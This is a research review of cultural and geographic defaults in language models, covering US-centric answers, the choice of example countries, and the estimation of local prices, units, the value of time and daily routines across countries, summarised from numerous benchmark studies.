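Researchers wrote the prompts for both of these studies to expose a default. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how often the problem arises in ordinary use, with 3,077 questions that people had put to chatbots. The questions, all in English, cover sensitive subjects such as health, money, law and personal safety. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered them with and without web search, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the replies.

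A reply failed the US-bias criterion if the question didn't indicate a country and the reply presented American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. A reply passed if it included a warning that the information was American. One failing reply answered "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" by listing the Internal Revenue Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and other American employers.

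On average, 9.13 per cent of replies failed without web search and 13.13 per cent failed with it. Claude's failure rate roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21 per cent, and GPT-5.4's rose from 3–5 per cent to 8–10 per cent, but Gemini's fell from about 14 to 9 per cent. Ceron and colleagues report no significant effect for Claude or GPT-5.4, but they tested only whether search reduced failures, so no increase could have counted as significant. A likely reason for the increase is that English searches return many American pages, though the study did not test this.

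These percentages are not directly comparable with LocQA's. Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere, so the failure rate among questions that depend on the country must be higher than 9 per cent. But some of the people who asked were probably American and got an answer that suited them.

The criterion is also hard to apply. Two of the researchers marked a sample of replies, and their agreement on US bias was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion it rose to 0.40, still the lowest for any criterion they report. For example, reasonable people can disagree on whether a reply about making money assumes an American reader when it recommends DoorDash and Craigslist but mentions no American law.

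### Why another kind of question leads to Japan

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) seems to contradict the idea of an American default. Its dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), contains 1,320 questions about culture, such as "What traditional dances exist?" and "What is the role of neighbors?", translated into 24 languages. Each question left the region or place blank, with an instruction for the model to choose one. Another model then noted which countries the reply mentioned.

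Eight models answered in all 24 languages. About two-thirds of the time they chose a home country, meaning one where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43 per cent for Command R to 78 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan came first with about 13,300 mentions, and the United States had about 9,500. Five models named Japan more often, two named the United States more often, and one was evenly split. Even in English, where the United States counts as a home country, Japan appeared in 27 per cent of replies and the United States in 19 per cent.

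Question wording can explain much of the contrast with LocQA. Someone who asks for the emergency number wants the one that works where they are, so a model that answers with a single number has in effect guessed their location. CROQ's questions call for an example instead, and someone asked to describe some country's traditional dances might well choose a country with famous and distinctive traditions without assuming that the listener lived there.

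Subject matter may also help explain why the CROQ and LocQA results differ. In CROQ, the United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third place on politics and fourth on history. LocQA's questions are mostly about the state, which is closer to those subjects than to dance or family life. LocQA would also have missed a preference for Japan in most languages, because its bias score counts only American answers.

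LocQA's kind of question is the better guide to which country models assume for everyday quantities. A user who asks what time to invite guests wants a time that suits those guests, not an interesting example from elsewhere. The CROQ results suggest that telling a model to pick a country is a poor way to test its default, because the country it picks as an example may not be the one its other answers fit.

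### What the training text contributes

Both CROQ and the legal audit found that the language of a question strongly influences which country the model assumes. The likely source is the models' training text. English makes up about 45 per cent of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used for training, while Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, makes up 0.2 per cent. Text in a small language is mostly about the place where people speak it, while English text covers places around the world. Consistent with this, 83 per cent of the place references in CROQ's Assamese replies were to a country where Assamese is official, and the equivalent figure for English was 31 per cent. Across the 24 languages, replies in those with a larger share of Common Crawl tended to refer to a wider range of countries (a rank correlation of 0.84).

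Models can therefore assume the right country even when they answer questions about it poorly. When asked in Amharic, models chose a country where Amharic is an official language 77 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 correctly answered only about a quarter of BLEnD's Amharic questions about Ethiopia.

English training text comes disproportionately from a few countries. Most of the direct evidence is from image captions, which are easier to link to a country than other text. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States was the most frequent country in all four large collections it examined, with 13.6 to 21.2 per cent of the captions that could be assigned to a country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that the United States, Britain and Canada were over-represented in English captions, while Japan was the most frequent country in Japanese captions. *How Does "English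 (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), a related study of language varieties, describes a structural bias towards American English and audits six bodies of training text, including Wikipedia, to help explain it.

A share of about a fifth is still far below the 75 per cent of replies that described American rules when a model had to give one answer in English. Part of the gap arises because a model that always picks the most likely country turns a small lead into a large majority. Reporting bias, the habit of leaving the obvious unsaid, may explain another part. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) shows that people who describe pictures predictably omit certain kinds of information, and that models trained on these captions are then bad at reasoning that requires it. Giving the caption writers different instructions recovered some of the missing information.

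People often don't name their country when writing for readers who share it. An American writing for other Americans can mention dinner at half past six without saying where. A Spaniard writing about dinner in English probably has foreign readers and is more likely to add "in Spain". In an invented set of 100 texts about dinner, 70 come from a country where people dine early and 30 from one where they dine late. If 10 per cent of the early diners and half of the late diners name their country, 63 early and 15 late texts remain unlabelled. The early country then accounts for 81 per cent of the unlabelled texts, compared with 70 per cent of all the texts. A question that names no country resembles the unlabelled texts, so a model that has learned from them would give the early country too much weight. No study has yet measured how strongly this affects a model's choice of country.

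### What instruction tuning adds

If a model's default country changes after pretraining, the pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested for such a change by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt began with three solved examples that have the same answer everywhere, such as 2 + 2, so that the base models would reply in the right format. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias, while regional bias tended to fall.

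The tuned versions also gave more answers per question. The more this number rose with tuning, the more the US bias rose, with a correlation of 0.95. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuning trains models to offer several options and that the models keep including the United States among them.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese, the judge had only one country's answers and the American answer to look for. The same judge seems to have counted the answers. If so, it could hardly have recorded a longer list in those languages unless the list included the American answer, and the method itself would produce some of the correlation. The experiment shows that tuned models mention the American answer more often, but not that they are more likely to assume the user is American.

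CROQ offers a partial check, because its questions ask for one place. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions on the English questions. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in four, and the average rose from 299 to 343. However, base models failed to give a usable place for 243 questions on average, compared with 13 for tuned models. Per question answered, mentions of the United States fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.26. The figures therefore support a sharp increase only for Japan, although the study describes one for both countries.

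Its results for OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, show that most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. In one OLMo-2 model, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 at this stage, while in an OLMo-3 model mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395. Since the same kind of training increased mentions of different countries, the content of the example answers probably matters more than the method.

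Evidence from other languages comes from an experiment on cross-lingual alignment, which trains a model to represent the same content similarly across languages. Alignment helps with facts that hold everywhere. For example, a model that has read in English how much of the body is water can then answer the question in Korean. But alignment could also lead the model to give an American emergency number when asked in Korean. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) applied four alignment methods to a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. To test local knowledge, it used BLEnD questions in six languages with the country's name removed, so the language was the only clue to the right answer.

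All four methods raised the average score on general knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered the score on the BLEnD questions, by as much as 3.4 points. About 40 per cent of the BLEnD questions had an American or British answer among the options. With the three methods that involved further training, the model chose the American or British answer more often as training went on. One of these three was ordinary instruction tuning on 6,000 English examples and their translations.

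The model had to choose a single option, so this result cannot come from answers that list several countries. It is the best evidence that tuning can shift a model's default towards English-speaking countries when the user writes in another language. However, the changes are small, come from one model, and do not separate American answers from British ones. LocQA's much larger increase therefore probably combines a modest shift in the default with a greater tendency to list countries.

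Han and colleagues also tested whether the model still contained the lost local answers. They recorded its internal activity for questions with and without the country's name, calculated the average difference, and added it to the model's activity while it answered questions that named no country. This raised the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 46.9 to 48.1 per cent, so some of the local knowledge was present but unused. The most strongly aligned models responded less, and Han and colleagues believe that these models had permanently lost part of the knowledge.

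## How do price and distance estimates change with country, currency and unit?

If a model estimates American prices most accurately, it could simply convert an American price into euros for a user in France. The result will usually be wrong, because exchange rates don't account for differences in shop prices between countries. In an example from the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, an apple costs $0.50 in the United States and €0.60 in France, and a dollar buys €0.85. Converting the American price gives about €0.43, which is 29 per cent too low.

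Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that equalises what money buys. For apples it is 0.60 ÷ 0.50, or €1.20 per dollar, because a French shopper pays €1.20 for the apples that an American gets for a dollar. Dividing this by the exchange rate gives 1.41, so apples cost 41 per cent more in France. To get from an American price to a local one, a model therefore needs two factors:

**local price = US price × exchange rate × the item's price level relative to the United States**

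The price level differs from item to item. In the World Bank's example, the PPP for the whole French economy is €0.69 per dollar, which makes France 19 per cent cheaper overall even though its apples are more expensive. Using that rate for the apple would give €0.35, a worse estimate than the exchange rate gives.

Trade explains much of this variation. Phones are traded across borders, so their prices are similar everywhere before tariffs, subsidies and transport costs, while the price of a flat or a haircut depends on local conditions, especially wages. Suppose a dollar buys 100 crowns in a poorer country where rents are 30 per cent of the American level and prices in general are 50 per cent. An American rent of $1,500 converts to 150,000 crowns at the exchange rate and 75,000 at the general PPP, but the actual rent is 45,000. For a $500 phone, the exchange rate gives about the right price,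 50,000 crowns, while the general PPP gives 25,000.

### Where to find local prices

Checking a model's estimates requires real prices, and the largest collection comes from the World Bank's *International Comparison Program*. Its latest complete round, for 2021, covered 176 economies and had a core list of 651 household items, including 13 for rents. Participating countries report national averages for the year. The published results are mostly price levels for broad categories, and researchers have to apply for the detailed data. *Environmental impacts and monetary costs of healthy diets worldwide* (2025) used those data to get prices for 440 foods in 173 countries, though the average country reported only 105 of them. According to the United Nations (2025), the results for 2024 are due in 2027.

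The World Food Programme, a United Nations agency, publishes a database of more recent food prices, which the World Bank describes as covering 76 countries and about 1,500 markets. The database concentrates on foods such as maize, rice, beans, fish and sugar. *Monthly food price estimates by product and market* (Andrée, 2023) provides monthly figures for 3,290 markets in 40 countries, now running to April 2026.

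### Larger errors for poorer countries

In *WorldBench*, an early study, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) tested models against World Bank data, using national statistics instead of prices. They asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 figures about each country, including its population, unemployment rate and carbon dioxide emissions. They calculated the error by dividing the gap between the model's figure and the true one by the larger of the two, so estimates of half and double the true figure both have an error of 0.5.

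The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It also rose steadily as income fell, from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. The pattern does not hold for every kind of question. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which combined times with places, Llama3-70B did best on questions involving African countries.

Letting a model search the internet nearly removed the income gap in WorldBench. One model's error fell from 0.42 to 0.23, and the difference between its best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. National statistics are easy to look up because the World Bank's website has the answer for every country, but local details are harder to find. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) compared GPT-6 Luna with and without web search, and search significantly reduced invented information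 in only two of five cities. The neighbourhoods where the model invented the most stayed largely the same. The typical rent in one part of a city is probably more like these local details than like a country's population.

### The same quantity in different units

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, tested whether a model that knows a quantity in one unit can also give it in another. They used seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families, whose names include their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The questions covered three subjects:

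- GDP per capita, the value of what a country produces divided by its population, for 148 countries in 112 currencies
- 2,413 food prices from World Food Programme data for countries that use kilograms, and 369 American food prices, in ten units of weight
- distances between 3,120 pairs of cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and 780 pairs in the United States, in ten units of length

The researchers first let the models choose the unit. For food, the models always used pounds for the United States and kilograms elsewhere. They gave 73 per cent of American distances in miles and all distances outside the United States in kilometres. They gave GDP in US dollars 80 per cent of the time and in the local currency 17 per cent. The default unit mostly followed the place in the question, so a German who asks how far Dallas is from Houston may well get the answer in miles.

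Bui and colleagues then specified a unit and scored the answers with this formula:

**score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|estimate − truth| ÷ truth, 1))**

If the true price is 10, an estimate of 8 is 20 per cent out and scores 80. The error is capped at 1, or 100 per cent, so one wild estimate can't dominate the average. The cap also favours low estimates. An estimate of 5, half the true price, scores 50, while an estimate of 20, double the true price, scores 0. A logarithmic scale would give both the same score.

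The table gives the scores of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest models they tested.

| Quantity | Score in the default unit | Score in other units |
|---|---|---|
| Food prices in countries that use kilograms | 57 (kilogram) | 29 (pound) |
| Food prices in the United States | 73 (pound) | 75 (kilogram) |
| City distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan | 75 (kilometre) | 71 (mile) |
| City distances in the United States | 95 (mile) | 91 (kilometre) |
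| GDP per capita | 72 (US dollar) | 62 (euro), 59 (local currency), 3 (Sudanese pound) |

The largest everyday effect is the drop in score from 57 to 29 when the researchers asked for food prices per pound in countries that use kilograms. The model probably sometimes gave the price per kilogram instead. This is likelier than an inability to handle both units, because its scores for American food were about equal in each. A correct price per kilogram is 2.2 times too high as a price per pound, so it scores zero. Giving an American price per pound when asked for kilograms still scores 45, so the same mistake lowers the score much more outside the United States.

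Scores for less familiar units support this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 46 for prices per *peittha*, a Burmese unit of 1.63 kilograms, but only 17 for prices per *jin*, the half-kilogram unit of Chinese markets, even though the jin surely appears more often in its training data. An unconverted price per kilogram would score 61 as a price per peittha and zero as a price per jin. The explanation can't account for every score, since the older Llama 3.1 70B scored only 8 with the peittha.

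Scores in the default units better indicate how well models know local prices. The seven models averaged 66 on American food prices per pound and 42 on food prices elsewhere per kilogram. Both scores depend on which foods are included, and the American list came from a different source and had more meat and fruit. Still, the 24-point gap is among the most direct evidence that models estimate American prices better than those in other countries.

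### Rich and poor countries' currencies

On the GDP questions, the large models averaged 43 with the currencies of high-income countries. Bui and colleagues call this "34% better" than with the currencies of low-income countries, but they do not say whether they mean points or per cent, so the low-income average could be 9 or 32.

Part of this gap may come from the size of each currency's unit rather than from how well models know the currency. The six currencies with the best scores after the US dollar were the euro, the British pound and the dollars of Australia, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand. In 2021 one unit of each was worth between $0.71 and $1.37. A model that gave the dollar figure without converting it would therefore score 82 for the euro and 63 for the British pound, but almost nothing for the Sudanese pound, at about 300 to the dollar. South Korea is rich but has a small currency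 unit, at more than 1,100 won to the dollar. When the researchers asked in Korean, Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars, so the size of the unit seems to matter as well as the country's wealth.

GDP is not an everyday quantity either. Few people need Australia's GDP per capita in Japanese yen, and a model has probably never read that figure, so it must convert it from another currency. An Australian who asks the price of bread wants a figure in Australian dollars, which people write down often. The currency results are therefore better evidence about how models convert currencies than about how they estimate local prices.

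### What step-by-step reasoning repairs

Bui and colleagues tried two ways of helping the models convert. In one, they asked the model for the figure in the default unit, then the conversion rate, and then the calculation. In the other, known as chain-of-thought prompting, they told the model to explain briefly before answering.

Both methods worked well for the large models. Without them, the models' average score for GDP was 72 per cent lower in other currencies than in dollars, and either method almost eliminated this difference. For food in countries that use kilograms, the methods cut the loss from changing the unit from 59 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent. Smaller models improved less and still scored 31 to 44 per cent lower in other currencies.

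The explanations made answers longer and therefore more expensive. For currencies, an answer with an explanation cost about four times as much as a bare number. In 91 per cent of the currency explanations, the model started from the dollar figure. The researchers object that users whose currency is not the default would have to pay more for an equally accurate answer. Many current assistants reason before answering anyway, which makes this extra cost harder to notice.

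Reasoning helped the large models correct for the unit, but it didn't improve their underlying estimates of local prices, such as the price of rice. With reasoning, they scored 50 to 52 for food prices in units other than kilograms, close to the 54 they scored in kilograms without reasoning.

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to convert more reliably. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open systems 1,000 word problems twice, once with the original units and once with exact equivalents, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres. Four of the systems lost at most 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, three of them with reasoning turned off. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98 to 70 per cent, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. The problems supplied every quantity and used only related metric units, so they did not test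 whether the same models know an exchange rate or a local price.

### Knowing where places are

Switching between kilometres and miles lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on city distances by only three or four points. Rarer units were much harder. For the cities outside the United States, Llama scored less than 4 in the Thai *wa* and almost zero in the *ken*, a Japanese unit of 1.8 metres. In the default units, the seven models averaged 79 for American distances and 64 for those in the other four countries. The calculation is the same in every country, so the models probably know less about where the cities outside the United States are.

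*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested calculating distances separately from knowing where places are. Given the coordinates of two places, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 per cent on the distance between them. The average distance score across 14 models varied little between world regions, from 75 to 83 per cent. But when the models had to name the city at given coordinates, they were right 14.7 per cent of the time in North America and 2.6 per cent of the time in South Asia.

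Some mistakes came from assuming the wrong place by default. One task asked which of several places was far from the others, and the list included Rye in Australia. A model took it for the English town and picked the wrong place. A user in Victoria who asks how far it is to Rye could similarly get the distance to the English town, even if the model calculates perfectly.

Straight-line distances are also a poor guide to travel. Bui and colleagues used them for the German, Russian, Chinese and Japanese cities but prompted models only for the "distance between cities", so a model that gave the road distance, which most travellers need, would have lost points. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) came closer to real journeys by asking seven models to reconstruct routes. All seven scored lowest in Africa, where GPT-4.1 scored 33 per cent, compared with 65 per cent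 in Europe. A country-by-country test of road distances or journey times, with local data as the answer key, would be more useful for everyday questions, but such tests are hard to find.

### The price of an hour's wait in 193 countries

Some everyday quantities, such as the value of a person's time, have no listed price. An assistant that manages a user's appointments may have to decide whether a refund is worth an hour's wait, and its decision implies a value for that hour. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this value indirectly, by offering a model different sums on the user's behalf and recording whether it accepted each one.

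As the sum rises, the model typically changes from refusing to accepting. The researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from 0 to 1, to the replies:

**P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × offer))**

Fitting sets *a* and *b* so that the curve matches the replies as closely as possible. The switching point, −*a* ÷ *b*, is the offer at which the probability of acceptance is 50 per cent. If *a* is −12 and *b* is 2, for instance, the switching point is $6, and the model would accept $5 about 12 per cent of the time and $7 about 88 per cent.

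Cedro and colleagues measured the payment at which language models would accept an hour's wait or a five-kilometre walk, without naming a country. For the wait, it ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the walk, it ranged from €1.64 to €22.25, so the models treated the same distance very differently. Language also affected the payment for the wait, which for Llama 3.3 70B was €0.96 in English and €6.14 in French.

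He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, applied the method to 193 countries. They told the models where the user was, and that the user had already paid for an appointment, had no other plans and could wait in a room with snacks and a toilet. They tested five models on 49 offers, from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps, with three prompt wordings and five repetitions.

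The table gives the average switching points in US dollars. Its last column gives R², the share of the variation between countries that average income accounts for in a linear fit.

| Model | Africa | Asia | South America | Europe | R² with income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 0.39 |
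| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 20.7 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 0.24 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 12.2 | |

Every model gave its highest figures to Europe. Four gave their lowest to Africa, while Mistral Large 3 gave its lowest to South America. North America averaged only 9.3, but its 23 countries include those of Central America and the Caribbean, and each counts as much as the United States.

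Income explained the two Chinese models' figures very well and the other three models' figures poorly. GDP per capita at PPP fit less well for most models, with an R² of 0.64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.54 for GLM-5.2. This is unsurprising because GDP includes investment and government spending as well as what people earn. National survey scores for patience explained less than 30 per cent of the variation for every model.

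### How far to trust these figures

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on some models. With one wording, Mistral Large 3 estimated $25 for all 193 countries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same for most of them. GPT-5.4 Mini gave almost the same figure everywhere with one wording but distinguished between continents with the other two. Estimates from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed much less with the wording, so their figures are the most informative.

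In trial runs, Mistral Large 3's figure for Afghanistan ranged from $12.30 to more than $25, depending on how many offers the researchers made and how they spaced them.

The method's limits of $1 and $25 can make countries look more alike than they are. He and colleagues recorded any switching point above $25 as $25. At the lower end, GLM-5.2's African average is $1.10, close to the minimum. Its European figure is nearly six times as high, and the true ratio could be higher still.

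All the offers were in US dollars, which few of these users would receive for a delayed appointment. Changing the currency alone might make little difference. When *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) converted prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars, the models' valuations stayed broadly similar. But an offer of 4,000 shillings might lead a model to draw on local prices where an offer in dollars would not, and nobody has tested this across many countries. He and colleagues also named a country in every prompt, so their results don't show whose value of time a model assumes when no country is given.

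### Is a lower figure for a poorer country accurate or unfair?

The case for accuracy starts with purchasing power. Where prices are 40 per cent of the American level, $5 buys as much as $12.50 does in the United States. Wages matter too, because the user could have earned money during an hour spent waiting. Research cited by He and colleagues puts the value of time in low- and middle-income countries at about half of after-tax wages. An assistant that demanded $12 for every user would cost poorer users money, because it would turn down $8 on behalf of someone who earns that in a day and would gladly have waited.

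The opposing view is that an assistant should not value one person's time less than another's because of where they live. A country's average income is also a poor guide to what a particular user earns; a lawyer in Nairobi, for example, may earn far more than the Kenyan average. And if businesses learn that assistants accept $1 for African users, they have no reason to offer more. *RupeeBias* (2026), a test of economic advice in India, similarly argues that users who get a low pay figure from a model may ask for or accept less.

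*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and LLaMA consistently gave Mexicans the lowest median salaries of the nationalities tested. It is reasonable to adjust a salary estimate for the country where someone works, since wages are lower in Mexico than in the United States, but a person's nationality does not determine where they work.

He and colleagues take no side and say there is no consensus on what would be fair. But their data show that income differences cannot justify every low figure. For each model, they fitted a line relating switching points to GDP per capita at PPP, and counted the countries above it. On average, 53 per cent of African countries and 52 per cent of European ones were above the line, but only 28 per cent of Asian and 24 per cent of South American ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, none of the 12 South American countries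 was above it. These two models therefore value a South American's hour less than that of someone in a similarly rich country elsewhere, which is hard to defend as accurate.

The African figure is less reassuring than it looks. For one wording, Claude Haiku 4.5's $25 answers placed 98 per cent of African countries above the line, which raised the average. The line also comes from the model's own answers, so it can show that a model treats similar countries differently but not that its estimates are at the right level overall. To check that level, researchers would need to know what people in each country would accept for the same wait.

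### Few tests of rents, wages and groceries

Researchers have rarely studied how models estimate the everyday prices that matter most to a household. No published study seems to check models' estimates of rents or wages against local data across many countries. For groceries, the food prices that Bui and colleagues used come closest, but they mainly cover staple foods.

Most tests of prices and pay stay within one country. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared salary estimates with 2,004 American wage records. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked what salary to request for a job in Denver, and varied the applicant but never the city. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) had models estimate product prices from descriptions, always in US dollars. *RupeeBias* used Indian market data, with prompts in English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), but did not compare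 India with another country. A model that knew only American wages and prices could do well on all of these tests except the Indian one.

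## What do models assume about times of day, durations and household routines?

Units of time are the same everywhere, but countries differ in what people do at a given hour and in what they call it. For *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter*, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018) collected 173 million tweets in late 2016 to compare what people call different times of day. They kept 10.5 million tweets whose country and local time they could establish and that contained "hello" or a greeting such as "good morning" in any of dozens of languages. The table gives average local times for tweets in the language shown.

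| Country (language) | Good morning | Good afternoon | Good night |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 08:33 | 13:26 | 21:06 |
| United Kingdom (English) | 09:07 | 14:31 | 19:49 |
| India (English) | 08:51 | 13:40 | 00:03 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 09:18 | 14:48 | 23:32 |
| Spain (Spanish) | 09:43 | 16:44 | 00:24 |
| Greece (Greek) | 09:46 | 17:13 | 23:29 |

The average Spanish "good afternoon" comes more than three hours after the American one. To find when the Spanish morning ends, the researchers counted *buenos días* and *buenas tardes* in each ten-minute interval and tested whether the split differed from 50–50 by more than chance. The morning greeting was clearly more common until 14:00, and the afternoon greeting was clearly more common from 14:40. The Spanish morning lasts until lunch, so a Spaniard who asks an assistant to book something for the end of the morning may well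 mean 13:30.

Greetings are only a rough guide to routines. *Bonjour* averages 12:37 in France because people say it all day, and "good night" averages 17:19 in Nigeria, which is too early to be a bedtime. A national average also hides differences within the country. In the United States, tweets of *buenos días* averaged 08:09, 24 minutes earlier than tweets of "good morning". In many countries the morning greeting came later at weekends, but the delay was smaller in India, perhaps because many people there work at weekends.

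### Recovering the hours from text

Shwartz surveyed people directly, and the Brazilians' average answer for the start of night was 15:16. They had to give separate hours for "evening" and "night", which are both *noite* in Portuguese. Even so, 15:16 is well before dark. Averaging may also have made the figure earlier. For example, if four people answer 19:00 and one answers midnight, written as 00:00, the plain average is 15:12. In the United States and Italy, the average answer was within half an hour of the October sunset.

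Shwartz then tested whether a program could work out these hours without a survey, using three methods:

- **Wikipedia.** The program collected every clock time that appeared in the same paragraph as a word such as "evening". It then gave the five words start and end times so that the periods followed one another without overlapping and covered as many of the collected times as possible.
- **Multilingual BERT, by the hour.** This early language model learned to fill in missing words from Wikipedia in many languages. It completed sentences such as "It happened in the evening, at ___", and the program turned the probabilities of the different hours into periods in the same way.
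- **Multilingual BERT, by the boundaries.** The model completed "The evening starts at ___" and "The evening ends at ___".

The score is the percentage of minutes in the day for which a method and the survey gave the same word. The last column uses the Twitter greetings instead of Wikipedia.

| Language | Wikipedia | BERT, by the hour | BERT, by the boundaries | Greetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.3 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 80.7 |
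| Hindi | 80.4 | 54.2 | 63.5 | 60.7 |
| Italian | 90.1 | 80.6 | 55.3 | 71.9 |
| Portuguese | 65.0 | 77.3 | 95.5 | 79.5 |

Wikipedia worked best in three of the four languages, though in English it still gave the wrong word for nearly four hours of the day. BERT hardly distinguished between hours. The entropy of its guesses, a measure of how evenly they were spread, averaged 3.09 across languages, close to the 3.18 that a perfectly even spread over 24 hours would give. BERT's score of 95.5 per cent in Portuguese is hard to interpret because the Brazilian afternoon, evening and night overlapped heavily in the survey, and any word that fitted a minute counted as right.

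Counting times in text has its own faults. In three of 25 English passages that Shwartz checked, the "time" was a Bible verse, such as 1:19. In Finnish, 82 per cent of the collected times appeared with the word for night, and the program's estimate of the Finnish night ran from 16:00 until noon. The method also estimates hours for each language, not each country, so its Portuguese hours probably fit Brazil better than Portugal, where people tweet "good morning" 52 minutes later.

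These results show that ordinary text contains usable information about local hours. They are weak evidence about today's assistants, which learn from far more text. Miao and colleagues tested newer models but set no correct answer for time words, so their results can't be compared with these scores.

### A clock that starts at sunrise

Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise and sunset, which they set at 6 am and 6 pm, so 11:30 am is 5:30 in the morning and 8 pm is two o'clock. Only the way of expressing the time differs, as with miles and kilometres, but a model that doesn't account for the convention will be wrong by six hours.

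Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, tested five Google models on Swahili times, with 2,000 automatically generated examples for each question pattern. The three smaller models got none right. The largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 13.6 per cent, and its successor, PaLM 2, scored 69 per cent. PaLM 2 averaged 83.9 per cent on the study's more general Swahili tests, so weak Swahili alone can't explain its lower score on times.

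All five models date from 2023 or earlier. Adding or subtracting six hours should be easy for current models, but they also have to recognise when the conversion is needed. For example, a Swahili speaker who asks in English for a reminder at two o'clock could mean 14:00, 08:00 or 20:00.

### Spain by the clock and by the sun

Time-use diaries record routines better than greetings do. Martín Olalla (2014), in *Is Spanish time schedule really weird?*, compared working-day diaries collected in Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2000 and 2009. Except for starting work, Spaniards did nearly everything later by the clock than Italians and Britons did.

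Part of this lateness comes from the 72 minutes by which Spain's clocks run ahead of the sun. That figure follows from a formula, in hours:

**clock time − solar time = time-zone offset − longitude ÷ 15**

The offset is the number of hours the time zone is ahead of Greenwich, and longitudes west of Greenwich are negative. Mainland Spain's offset is one hour and its average longitude is about −3 degrees, which gives 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 hours. After this correction, the three countries' timetables agree to within about half an hour, and Spaniards get up, eat breakfast and leave home slightly earlier than people in the other two countries.

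Spain moved its clocks forward in 1940 and never moved them back. Martín Olalla suggests that Spaniards then gradually shifted their days later by the clock until their routines matched the sun again. This explanation holds only if their routines matched the sun before 1940, which these diaries cannot show.

The time zone doesn't shift every activity equally. Martín Olalla (2018), in *The winter day as an constraint for human activity in Western Europe*, added Denmark, France and Ireland and looked only at people who worked on the day of the diary. In all six countries work began at around 08:00, but it ended later the further south people lived. He attributes this to daylight on the shortest day of the year, when the sun rises between 08:00 and 09:00 in most of western Europe but sets at much more varied clock times. The sun sets at almost the same moment in London and Paris, for example,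 when it is 15:45 in London and 16:45 in Paris.

A model that assumed a British day for a Spanish user would get the start of work about right but put dinner nearly three hours too early. Shifting a British timetable by a fixed number of hours cannot produce a Spanish one, so a model has to learn the time of each activity separately.

Written accounts of a country's routines can also mislead. A Spanish parliamentary report of 2013, quoted by Martín Olalla, put dinner at ten o'clock, and a *New York Times* headline of 2014 called Spain the land of 10 pm dinners. A model that learned the Spanish dinner time from such sources could overshoot the actual peak of 21:25 by about half an hour, even if it assumed the right country.

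### How long does a wedding last?

Durations can differ between countries by far more than a few hours. In *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) asked people in the United States and India about births, comings of age, weddings, funerals, birthdays and New Year, including where and when each usually takes place, who matters most and how long it lasts. Americans said that weddings and funerals last a few hours, while Indians said that weddings last several days and funerals 13 days. Both groups gave similar durations for the other four events.

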